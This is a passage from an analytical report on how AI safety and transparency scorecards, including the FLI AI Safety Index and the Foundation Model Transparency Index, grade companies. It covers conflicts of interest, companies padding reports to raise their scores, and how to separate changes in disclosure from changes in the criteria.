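The AI Safety Index leaves out the security of model weights for lack of public information. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed security measures against theft or leaks. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say the index led some companies to make new disclosures. A grader who assumes that companies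 won't answer a question may miss information they would give if asked.

Companies that keep information private sometimes explain why. Anthropic described the missing information as proprietary on 27 indicators, using the same sentence each time. Google acknowledged that it didn't disclose information on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons for some of them, such as the risk that details about its training data would help someone tamper with that data. Both companies' explanations could qualify as "withheld with a reason", but Google's specific reasons are easier to examine.

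Disclosures made after release complicate the grading of a single safety report, because the original readers didn't have them. Suppose Report B's developer sees the draft grade and publishes biological test results as detailed as those in its cyber section. B's presence score would rise from 50% to 75%, and its adequacy score from 45% to 67.5%. A grader should publish both sets of scores with their dates, so the developer gets credit for filling the gap but readers can still see that the gap existed at release.

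### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute surveys companies about subjects on which they publish little. It sent the latest version of the survey on April 20, 2026, and describes it as having 35 questions, though the question counts listed for its four parts add up to 34.

| Part of the survey | Questions |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policies | 16 |
| External safety testing before release | 6 |
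| Internal use of models | 3 |
| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 9 |

Two of the questions cover a company's relationship with each outside evaluator, including financial and governance ties and whether the evaluator depends on the company for business. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, reviewers had complained that external reviewers were not truly independent. The new wording lets the institute count every outside test and judge the tester's independence separately. For example, a company could report tests by an unaffiliated university team and by a contractor that gets most of its income from the company. Both would count as external testing, but reviewers could give the university team's tests more weight.

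Five of the nine companies responded in Summer 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The Future of Life Institute notes that this was the first time xAI had not responded since the index began.

The Future of Life Institute also received five responses in Winter 2025, when its index covered eight companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Z.ai answered both surveys. xAI answered only in 2025 and Meta only in 2026. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek answered neither, and the index did not cover Mistral until 2026.

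A company's answers can give reviewers information that isn't public. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with sharing more details about its whistleblower policy, which it had not yet published, and promising to release a public version soon. The details probably came from the survey, since nearly half of the questions were about whistleblowing, but the institute doesn't explicitly say so.

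The institute includes the completed surveys in its Summer 2026 report and marks the answers in the evidence sheets that reviewers use. Publishing the answers is better than sharing evidence privately, because readers can examine the same answers and point out mistakes. The answers are still companies' own accounts of their practices.

Companies get credit for engaging with the survey, but it is hard to tell how much responding affects a grade beyond that. xAI's governance grade fell from a D to an F in the edition where it stopped responding, and Meta's rose from a D to a D+ when it answered. But Z.ai answered both surveys, and its grade also fell from a D to an F. Reviewers also had other new evidence, and the panel had changed slightly.

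The institute's published method has no stage at which companies see draft grades. This protects reviewers from lobbying, but a company may not learn until the grade is public that a reviewer misunderstood its answer. Before the panel assigns grades, the institute could ask companies to check only the evidence sheets for factual errors. Companies could then correct a wrong date or point to a missing document without arguing over whether they deserve a B or a C.

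### Graders with ties to the companies they grade

SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and then scored that framework alongside 11 others. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, one to the list of companies and one to the scores. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

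SaferAI's involvement could have raised G42's score, even though that score was only 24% and even if every researcher graded fairly, because people who know a rubric's criteria can recommend commitments that satisfy them. G42 scored close to the median in three of the four dimensions. In the fourth, risk governance, it scored 38%, compared with a median of 20%, and only Anthropic scored higher. The scores alone can't show whether G42's framework is simply good on governance or whether SaferAI's advice was most useful for meeting the criteria there.

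SaferAI reviewed G42's scores internally and published its reasoning, as it usually does, but Stelling and colleagues describe no separate procedure for G42. They could have asked someone outside SaferAI to score G42 independently on all 65 criteria and published both sets of results. This would have checked for favoritism with far less work than scoring all 780 items. It would not have removed any advantage G42 gained from advice based on the criteria, so the disclosure should appear beside G42's score in every table.

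A conflict of interest arose during the transparency index project when Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalized all the scores by then, that he took no part afterward and that another lead author, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed his contributions. Google scored 41, almost exactly the average. The statement by Wan and colleagues gives his start date but not when he began discussing the job with Google. Graders should disclose both dates, because a conflict can begin before someone changes employers.

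The team also lists older ties. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, and Percy Liang consulted for Microsoft until 2023 and cofounded the AI company Together AI. The Stanford centers that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, which got the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues say these partnerships did not affect the scoring. Readers can partly check this by comparing IBM's disclosures with the indicators, because the team publishes the companies' reports.

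The team used an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search for evidence about six companies, including Anthropic. Any resulting bias was probably small, because the team didn't rely on the agent alone. Still, a grader could easily avoid this risk by using another company's model for the Anthropic search.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest, but the institute itself campaigns on the issues it grades. One of its indicators records whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could have careful safety practices and still disagree with the proposed ban, so a grader could separate the two by reporting endorsements without counting them toward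 the grade.

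## Raising a score without disclosing more

SaferAI publishes all 65 of its criteria, so a company can write to them without SaferAI's help. Companies can learn from published criteria what graders want to know and which points are easiest to earn. A company can earn some of those points while telling readers little or nothing new.

### Padding Report A

Suppose Report A's developer wants a better adequacy score but doesn't want to release any results. It expands each of the report's four sentences into two paragraphs. In the biology section, it now names three tests, describes their questions and explains how staff prompted the model. All of this is true, but the developer had already published it in a blog post. The section still ends with "no significant concerns" and contains no scores.

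Under general anchors like SaferAI's, the original sentences scored 25%, the level for limited information. The longer sections could score 50%, the level for a structured approach with important gaps. That would raise Report A's average to 50%, above Report B's 45%, even though Report B would still be the only one with test results.

This works only if the grader considers the report alone. A grader who accepts all public documents would already have given credit for the blog post, so copying it into the report would not raise the score.

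The Foundation Model Transparency Index has rewarded restating facts in this way. For the first edition, its team searched for evidence and sometimes credited passages that the companies didn't think qualified. From 2024, companies that wrote their own reports had to state each fact explicitly. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the example of who owns the hardware used to train a model. A company that thought the answer too obvious to write down got no point. The team had a good reason for this rule, which was to let anyone rescore a company and get the same result, but the rule also lets a company gain a point by repeating something the public already knows.

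### Answering the easy questions

Companies can also earn points for discussing a topic without reporting a result. The 2024 index had separate indicators for describing a model's risks, demonstrating them and evaluating them. The 14 developers scored much higher on describing risks than on evaluating them.

| What the developer disclosed | Developers earning the point |
|---|---|
| A description of risks | 12 of 14 |
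| A demonstration of risks | 8 of 14 |
| An evaluation of unintentional harm, such as bias | 5 of 14 |
| An evaluation of intentional harm, such as disinformation | 4 of 14 |

The index's team saw the same pattern for safeguards and data labor. Measuring a risk takes much more work than describing it, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone was gaming the index. But each point counts the same, so a company that wants a higher score has little reason to start with the points that take the most work.

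### Saying that a practice does not apply

The same edition had seven indicators on data labor, the human work of creating or labeling training data. They covered topics such as wages, location and legal protections. The average score rose from 17% in 2023 to 50% in 2024, partly because three developers disclosed that they used no data labor from outside their organizations. These were Microsoft, Mistral, and the BigCode project with Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which the index counts as one developer. Without them, the 2024 average was 36%.

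These percentages imply that all three developers earned every available point. With 14 developers and seven indicators, there are 98 points in total, so 50% is 49 points. The other 11 developers earned 36% of their 77 points, or 28, which leaves 21 points for the three, or seven each.

A company that says it uses no outside data labor is making a real disclosure. Readers learn that they don't need to investigate a contractor's pay or working conditions, and a former contractor could prove the claim false. But the company can make this disclosure in one sentence, without collecting any data or revealing anything embarrassing. Among developers that used outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them.

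Some companies asked the index's team to mark certain indicators as "not applicable", but its yes-or-no scoring had no such option. A company with 50 points out of 100, including seven for having no outside data workers, would have 43 out of 93, or about 46%, if those indicators didn't count.

Companies have also earned points by admitting that they can't do something. OpenAI's score rose by one point between the 2023 and 2024 editions, and its only new disclosure was about detecting machine-generated content. OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn an inaccurate detector and implied that it couldn't identify text from GPT-4. The point seems deserved, because teachers and publishers would want to know about this limitation.

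Points for saying that someone else has the information are harder to judge. In 2025, Wan and colleagues began awarding a point when a company said that it lacked information and named the organization that held it. They generally did the same when a contract prevented disclosure, if the company was clear about the contract. The rule is fair to a company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much electricity they use, and readers learn whom to ask. But it can produce odd comparisons. Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, earned all five points for usage data while Anthropic earned three, even though Anthropic had published findings from a million consumer conversations and Writer said that it lacked key information from the businesses deploying its models. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, so Writer probably earned the point for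 those statistics by naming who had them.

### Pledges, signatures and firm promises

Five of the ten indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Information Sharing domain concern voluntary cooperation:

- reporting to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process
- signing the EU's Code of Practice
- the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit
- answering the institute's own survey
- endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence

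If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, these five would make up half of the domain and about 8% of the overall grade. A company can sign a document or endorse a statement without telling anyone what its models can do. However, the G7 process requires companies to submit detailed disclosures, and the Seoul indicator covers whether they kept their commitments. Survey answers can also contain new information, although the indicator records only that the company responded.

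A company can sign safety pledges and still disclose little. Mistral signed the EU's Code and made the Seoul commitments, which included publishing a safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues found that it had not published one. The institute's reviewers gave it a D- for Information Sharing, tied for the lowest grade in that domain. Meta, which had not signed the Code as of late 2025, got a D+. Reviewers can give pledges little weight, but readers can't see whether they did.

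Firm wording in a safety framework can be just as empty. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that completes all 20 of its hacking tasks. Its best model completes 14, and staff expect serious danger at 16, so the promise would allow the company to release a model that its own staff consider dangerous. SaferAI would still score this promise above a vaguer one, just as it would give credit for a promised audit by an unqualified auditor.

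Setting an easy threshold conceals less than padding does, because readers can criticize a stated threshold, but it could still mislead people who see only the score. Demanding thresholds carry a risk for the company, because its models may cross them. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's cyber capabilities exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework, and the final version, from August 2025, no longer had those thresholds. The timing doesn't establish why xAI removed them, but a company with easier thresholds would not have had a model that exceeded them.

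### Longer answers with less in them

Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had become longer over the index's three editions, partly because the team had given more specific instructions. Some of the longer answers contained less information. In 2024, Meta reported training its model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025, it gave the chip type, total computing hours and how it had calculated power consumption, but not the number of chips.

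AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024. The next year, it instead described its suppliers' sustainability programs and linked to their websites. A reader skimming the report would still find an environmental section, but it had no figures for the model.

The graders noticed both omissions, so these cases don't show that readers were misled by length. But the graders had the previous year's answers and a scoring standard for each item, which someone reading a 200-page system card for the first time doesn't have.

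A less precise answer can still earn the same score. In 2024, AI21 Labs listed 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025, it described "about 1,500 processors" with a rough 60:40 split between the two suppliers, but the change didn't affect its score.

### Evidence that companies write to the rubric

The clearest evidence is IBM's answers for the 2025 transparency index. The index's team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for every indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the examples' format. Different companies' answers also became more alike and more directly covered the elements needed for a point. Wan and colleagues attribute the greater similarity to the examples.

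IBM got its high score at least partly by disclosing information. It earned six points that no other company did. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Those figures are useful to investors and researchers, regardless of who designed the format.

There is less evidence for deliberate gaming. Stelling and colleagues warn that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations, but they don't identify a company that did so. A company might also choose to be graded on its most transparent model instead of its most important one. Companies picked their own flagship models for the 2024 index, and its team acknowledged that it couldn't rule this out without knowing more about the companies' operations.

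Companies may also aim for a score that is just good enough. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that works on AI safety. In the 2025 transparency index, these five ranked fourth to eighth out of 13 companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid particularly low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

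The cluster is slightly looser than this ranking implies. The paper's discussion of the forum gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but its other sections give them 46 and 31, which are consistent with the published average for all 13 companies. The paper also puts DeepSeek, which isn't a member, at 32, so Meta would be ninth.

The five companies also reached their scores in different ways. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70. Its score had fallen by 29 points since 2024, so it probably wasn't managing it closely. Wan and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but five companies are too few to test it, and large companies with similar lawyers and competitors might end up in the middle without aiming for it.

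### Making empty points harder to earn

The most direct remedy is to require a specific number or decision. Under the hypothetical levels for cyber tests described earlier, a report gets 50% only if it names each test and gives its score. If the other three criteria had similar levels, the padded Report A would stay at 25%, because its extra paragraphs contain no scores.

Report B would lose points too. It doesn't compare its cyber results with human experts or a danger threshold, so a strict grader would cut that section's score from 90% to 50%. If its external testing still earned 90%, its average would fall from 45% to 35%. B would rank above A again, but a report with real test results would have lost 10 points under a rule meant to penalize padding. Requiring numbers is also a problem when they are dangerous to publish, and developers can choose figures that sound precise but don't mean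 much.

Graders could instead penalize unsupported claims. Suppose a reassuring conclusion with no evidence scores −10% and silence scores zero. Report A's original four sentences would average −10%, and its developer could raise the score to zero by deleting them. Readers would lose even the statement that the developer had tested for biological risk. Giving zero to both silence and unsupported reassurance would be better, because it removes the reward for the reassurance without encouraging the developer to delete it.

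Spot checks would help graders catch false claims, which are a different problem from padding. A grader could pick a few claims at random and ask the developer for the records behind them. If five of a report's 40 factual claims were false, checking eight would have about a 69% chance of catching at least one. Spot checks would be a valuable addition to an index like the Future of Life Institute's, which has to rely on company reports being truthful. But they would need companies' cooperation and probably confidentiality agreements, and they wouldn't catch the padding in Report A, because all of it is true.

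Unannounced criteria would make it harder to prepare empty answers. A grader might publish the general topics, then score a few extra items that companies haven't seen. But each item would only surprise companies once, and they could fairly complain that nobody had told them what to disclose. Hidden criteria would also weaken one of the main benefits of grading. The 2024 index argues that clear targets help employees who want their companies to be more open, and those employees can't point to a target they don't know about. It would be fairer to publish every criterion but not say which ones will be checked in detail.

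A separate score for new information would deal with padding most directly. The 2024 index recorded which points came from information that companies had not previously made public. These accounted for 14.2 points of the average score of 58, so companies would have averaged about 44 on what was already public. The padded Report A would get zero for new information, whatever its adequacy score.

Someone has to search the existing record to establish what is new, which brings back much of the work that company-prepared reports save. A company that has always been open would look worse than a secretive one that had just started publishing. If new information earned prestige, companies might also hold it back until the next grading round. For these reasons, it is better to publish the figure for new information next to the main score than to add it to the total.

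### Writing to a good rubric

A strong reply to these worries is that companies are supposed to write to the rubric. A grader who wants developers to publish their danger thresholds should be pleased when one does so to gain a point, because the motive doesn't make the threshold less useful. Standard answers are also easier to compare, and a company that copies IBM's approach would have to disclose a great deal to match its score.

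An analogy from facial recognition supports this reply, though it involves measured performance rather than disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* recounts how researchers in 2017 found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. A second audit a year later found that these three companies had narrowed their gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original three had in 2017.

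Five companies are too few to prove that the first audit caused the improvement, but the result fits the idea that companies work on what outsiders measure. The facial recognition companies had to change their systems' performance to get better results, whereas Report A's developer only had to change its text. Before publishing a criterion, graders can check it for this weakness by writing the least informative paragraph that would satisfy it. If that paragraph contains nothing a reader could use, the criterion needs rewriting.

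## Changing the criteria between editions

When a grader rewrites a criterion to close a loophole, a report that earned the point last year can lose it this year with no change in its text. Keeping the old wording avoids this, but it leaves the loophole open and lets the criteria go out of date. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's original 2023 indicators had nothing on synthetic training data or on the protocols that AI agents use to work with other software, so by 2025 a company could have done well on them without mentioning either.

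Every scorecard with more than one edition has had to choose between keeping its scores comparable and keeping its criteria current. That choice affects how much readers can learn from a headline about scores going up or down.

### The transparency index's rise and fall

The transparency index's average score rose by 21 points in its second edition and fell by 17 in its third, and the team made an important change for each of those editions.

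| Edition | Average score | Companies | Indicators | Who prepared the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | The original 100 | The index's team |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | The same 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted from old ones, 55 new | Seven companies, with the team preparing the other six reports |

The team kept the same criteria in 2024, so a change in criteria can't explain that year's rise. Much of the improvement came from information that companies published for the first time in their reports to the index. The rest could have come from the different set of companies, from information that companies had published elsewhere since 2023, or from companies pointing to evidence that the team had missed.

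The fall in 2025 is harder to explain because it isn't obvious whether the new set of indicators is stricter overall. Wan and colleagues made some indicators stricter, such as those on whether outsiders can reproduce a company's tests. They made others easier by limiting them to a company's five largest data sources or by giving credit to companies that named whoever held the missing information.

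They also merged some indicators, which can lower a score even if each requirement stays the same. A company that discloses two of five basic facts about its model would earn two points if each fact had its own indicator, but none if a single indicator required all five.

The team graded nine companies in both 2024 and 2025. The paper gives most of their scores or score changes. Stanford CRFM reports that AI21 Labs' score fell by less than 10 points, so its 2024 score must have been between 67 and 75.

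| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average** | **54 to 55** | **49** | **−5 to −6** |

These nine companies' scores fell by only 5 or 6 points on average, about a third of the fall in the overall average. The rest came from changes in which companies the index graded. The companies that left had scored well in 2024, averaging somewhere in the 60s. Microsoft, for example, declined to take part in 2025, and Stability AI didn't respond. Their departure lowered the overall average by about 3 points. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5 and lowered it by another 8.5 points.

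Even the smaller fall wasn't due only to changes in disclosure. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and the average for the other seven companies fell by only 1 or 2 points. Individual scores changed much more, with IBM and Writer gaining a combined 47 points and Meta and OpenAI losing a combined 43.

Mistral's score also fell partly because the team graded an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed-weight model, Mistral Medium 3, in 2025.

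Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the headline fall may have several causes, and they compare the nine companies. But their conclusion that the progress of 2024 has "deteriorated" is too simple. Most of the nine scored lower, while two scored much higher, and the criteria changed for all of them.

Six companies appeared in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They averaged 36 in 2023, about 53 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all of the net gain from 2023 to 2025. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

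### Disclosures that companies stopped making

Some of the best evidence that companies became less open comes from comparing a company's statements from two years to see whether the later one omits a fact given in the earlier one. This comparison doesn't depend on scores.

In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10²³ computing operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It estimated the carbon emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes, too wide a range to be very informative. The company left these figures out in 2025, and no change in the rubric could have caused that.

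Wan and colleagues found several other cases:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), in 2024 but not in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- Meta listed the kinds of behavior it restricted in Llama 2, but published no similar list for Llama 4.
- OpenAI described in its GPT-4 system card how it warns, suspends and bans users who break its rules. Its o3 card has much less about enforcement.

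These cases show that some companies withheld certain facts about newer models, but not how common this was. Wan and colleagues chose them as examples, and a fair count would also include cases where a company disclosed something for the first time. A system card may also be shorter because information has moved to another page.

The team could have used the nine unchanged indicators to count how many scores gained a point, lost one or stayed the same. Nine companies appear in both editions, which gives 81 pairs of company and indicator to compare. The paper gives examples of changes on these indicators but no total. A total would have been rough, because nine out of 100 indicators is a small sample, but it would have compared the same companies on the same criteria.

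### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has changed its criteria more gradually. In its first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, published in December 2024, seven reviewers graded six companies in six domains. The second edition, *FLI AI Safety Index*, followed in July 2025. The grading scale has stayed the same in the published reports since the first edition.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
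|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

For the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute removed two indicators based on tests of how well models resist attacks, one by the UK's AI Safety Institute and the other by Cisco, because nobody could repeat the tests on newer models. It replaced the indicators with benchmarks that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, could run on every new model. It also added three indicators to Information Sharing, on the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and the superintelligence statement.

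The institute says it kept 32 of the previous 34 indicators. One replacement and three additions would bring the total to 36, but the edition has 35. One of the counts must be wrong, and readers would need the indicator lists from both editions to find out which.

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in that edition and Z.ai's nearly doubled. One possible reason is that the grading sheets the institute gave its reviewers explained Chinese regulation for the first time. The institute added the explanation because it worried that reviewers were judging Chinese companies by American and British habits of voluntary disclosure. A reviewer who learned that Chinese law requires companies to report incidents might give a company more credit than before, even if the company had published nothing new. The panel also gained two members, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

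Some of the gains may also reflect real improvements. The institute credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking more openly about frontier risks, and Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. But the published scores don't separate the effects of these improvements from those of the new guidance. Both companies lost about half or more of their gains in the next edition, although reviewers still had the explanation of Chinese rules.

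### Which 2026 grades could the new indicators have changed?

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, both in Current Harms. One, Major Safety Incidents & Response, covers how a company handles serious harms linked to its products. The other, Military Use of AI, covers a company's defense work and the safeguards on it.

These additions could have directly affected only one of the six domains. Across the eight companies in both editions, 35 of the 48 domain grades changed.

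| Domain | New indicators | Grades that rose | Grades that fell | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Current Harms | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Governance and Accountability | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Information Sharing | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Only six of the 35 changes were in Current Harms. The other 29 must have had other causes, such as changes in what companies did or published, in the models the institute graded, or in the reviewers. Two of the eight Winter reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, weren't on the Summer panel, and Robert Trager joined it. The institute also began asking companies about their ties to outside evaluators, which could have lowered some grades in Risk Assessment, where Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+.

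In Current Harms, Meta and DeepSeek fell from a D+ to a D-, and the new indicators could be the reason. Z.ai rose from a D to a C-, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba Cloud each rose by one step. Anthropic's rise is a little surprising, because reviewers criticized its "questionable military engagements". Reviewers may have given more weight to its benchmark results or liked how it responded to incidents, but readers can't tell because all nine indicators share one grade.

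The effect on the overall scores is limited, though. xAI got an F in Current Harms both times, and an F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7. The domain makes up one sixth of the total, so it can account for at most about 0.12 of the 0.52-point fall in xAI's overall score. OpenAI's Current Harms grade rose, so the new indicators can explain why it narrowly missed a C+ only if its score in that domain would have risen more without them. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth despite its lower Current Harms grade.

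### Same criteria, revised frameworks

SaferAI made its largest change between its first and second editions, when it narrowed its grading from all public documents to safety frameworks alone. A company's 2024 rating therefore isn't comparable with its later ones. When companies revised their frameworks during the next assessment, SaferAI rescored them. If it applied the same criteria to both versions, any difference in score came from the new text or from the scorer's judgment. Changes in transparency index scores have many more possible causes.

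The AI Safety Index roughly shows how revising a framework affects a company's grade, because its Safety Frameworks domain has used the same four indicators, taken from SaferAI, in the last two editions. Meta rose from a D+ to a C- after adding detail on how it identifies risks. Google DeepMind fell from a C+ to a C even though it had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use. Reviewers wanted it to restore earlier commitments to pause development that it had weakened, and the additions may not have made up for that.

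Anthropic had also weakened its pause commitments, but its grade rose from a C+ to a B-. Alibaba Cloud rose from an F to a D- without publishing a framework. The institute attributes Alibaba's overall rating largely to Chinese regulation, so grades can change for reasons unrelated to a company's own documents, even in a domain with fixed indicators.

AI Lab Watch's scores from before and after May 2025 can't be meaningfully compared, because Stein-Perlman completely rewrote the scorecard that month. The difference between a company's old and new percentages would combine the effect of his new criteria with any changes the company had made. Starting over is reasonable for a one-person project whose author thinks the old version was poor.

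### Splitting a change into its causes

A grader can separate most of these causes by scoring both years' reports on both sets of criteria. Let *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> be the old and new evidence, and *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> the old and new criteria. For companies in both editions, the change in the average score splits into two parts:

$$S(E_2,C_2)-S(E_1,C_1)=\underbrace{S(E_2,C_1)-S(E_1,C_1)}_{\text{disclosure}}+\underbrace{S(E_2,C_2)-S(E_2,C_1)}_{\text{criteria}}$$

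The first part of the headline change is the effect of changing the evidence while keeping the criteria fixed. The second is the effect of changing the criteria on the same evidence. The rest comes from companies joining or leaving.

Suppose, for example, that the first edition's grader gives a point for any mention of each of the four topics, so Report A scores 100% and Report B scores 50%. In the second edition, the grader gives the point only if the report names the tests and gives their results. A's developer publishes the same four sentences again, while B's developer adds detailed results on biological risk.

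| | First-edition reports | Second-edition reports |
|---|---|---|
| Old criteria | A 100%, B 50%, average 75% | A 100%, B 75%, average 87.5% |
| New criteria | A 0%, B 50%, average 25% | A 0%, B 75%, average 37.5% |

The second edition also includes a third company, which discloses nothing and scores zero. Adding it lowers the published average from 37.5% to 25%. The headline figure would be a 50-point drop, from 75% to 25%, of which 12.5 points come from adding the third company and 37.5 from other changes.

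| Cause | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | +12.5 points |
| Criteria | −50 points |
| Company mix | −12.5 points |
| **Total** | **−50 points** |

One developer disclosed more and neither of the original two disclosed less, yet the average fell by two thirds.

In this example, the disclosure effect is 12.5 points on either set of criteria, but the two figures can differ. If B's developer had added only one vague sentence on biology, the effect would be 12.5 points on the old criteria and zero on the new ones. Publishing both figures is more useful than averaging them, because the gap shows that the new sentence earned credit only under the old criteria's loose wording.

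Different people may have scored the two years' reports, and the formula counts any difference in their strictness as a change in disclosure. To check for this, the current raters can rescore a sample of the old reports on the old criteria. If they give lower scores than the previous raters did, part of an apparent decline in disclosure is due to stricter grading.

Scoring old reports against new criteria can also be unfair to companies when the criteria cover subjects that hardly existed when the reports were written. A 2023 report would probably fail an indicator on agent protocols, but that wouldn't mean its developer had been secretive. The grader should leave such criteria out when scoring old reports and state how many were left out.

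Scoring companies on both the old and new indicators would be a lot of work for the transparency index team. Companies' 2025 reports cover only the new indicators, so the team would also have to ask companies about up to 91 old ones or search for the answers itself. Scoring only the criteria that both editions share takes less work, but there have to be enough of them.

The AI Safety Index could measure how much its new Current Harms indicators affected the 2026 grades by having reviewers give each company a second grade based only on the seven older indicators, then comparing the two. This would take little extra work. If all seven reviewers graded that domain, they would need to give 56 extra grades to cover the eight companies in both editions.

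### What each edition should publish

A change log covering every criterion would be the most useful addition. The log for the last two editions of the AI Safety Index might begin like this.

| Edition | Change | Reason the institute gave |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | Removed two one-off robustness tests | Nobody could repeat them on new models |
| Winter 2025 | Added the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks | They can run on each new model |
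| Winter 2025 | Added three indicators on voluntary commitments | To monitor participation more fully |
| Summer 2026 | Added safety incidents and military use | To track real harm and high-stakes uses |

A grader who splits, merges or rewords criteria should log which new ones came from which old ones. Wan and colleagues did this for their indicators and explained the main reasons for the changes. The log should also cover other changes, including those to the reviewers, their guidance, the evidence rules and the model graded for each company. DeepSeek's scores show that such changes could matter as much as a new indicator.

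Next to each new score, the grader should print the score under the old criteria, or under the criteria both editions share if a full rescore is impractical. The grader should also print the average for companies graded in both editions next to the headline average. In the 2025 transparency index, the headline average fell 17 points, while the average for companies in both editions fell 5 or 6.

Each dropped criterion needs its own reason. The institute's reason for removing the two robustness tests is easy to accept. Dropping a criterion because companies objected to it, or because nearly all of them failed it, would be more worrying, since readers would no longer see a continuing problem.

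Graders may also want to drop criteria that every company passes, since these don't help to rank companies. In the 2025 transparency index, for example, every company earned the points for publishing a change log and terms of use. But a company can stop disclosing something it once disclosed, as OpenAI did with its computing provider, and a grader who has dropped the criterion won't notice. Keeping a fixed core of perhaps 20 or 30 criteria, including some that every company now passes, would let graders catch this and still change the rest.

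## Why scorecards disagree about the same developer

A company's grade can change between editions of the same scorecard because the criteria changed. Grades can differ even more between scorecards published in the same month. In December 2025, the AI Transparency Atlas gave xAI about 80%, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave it 14 out of 100.

The table below shows how the main scorecards graded five companies.

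| Scorecard | Date | Scale | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 0–100% | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| SaferAI ratings, Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks published before February 2026 | 0–100% | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues | December 2025 | 0–100 | 46 | 35 | 41 | 31 | 14 |
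| AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues | December 2025 | 0–100% | About 80% | – | – | About 80% | About 80% |
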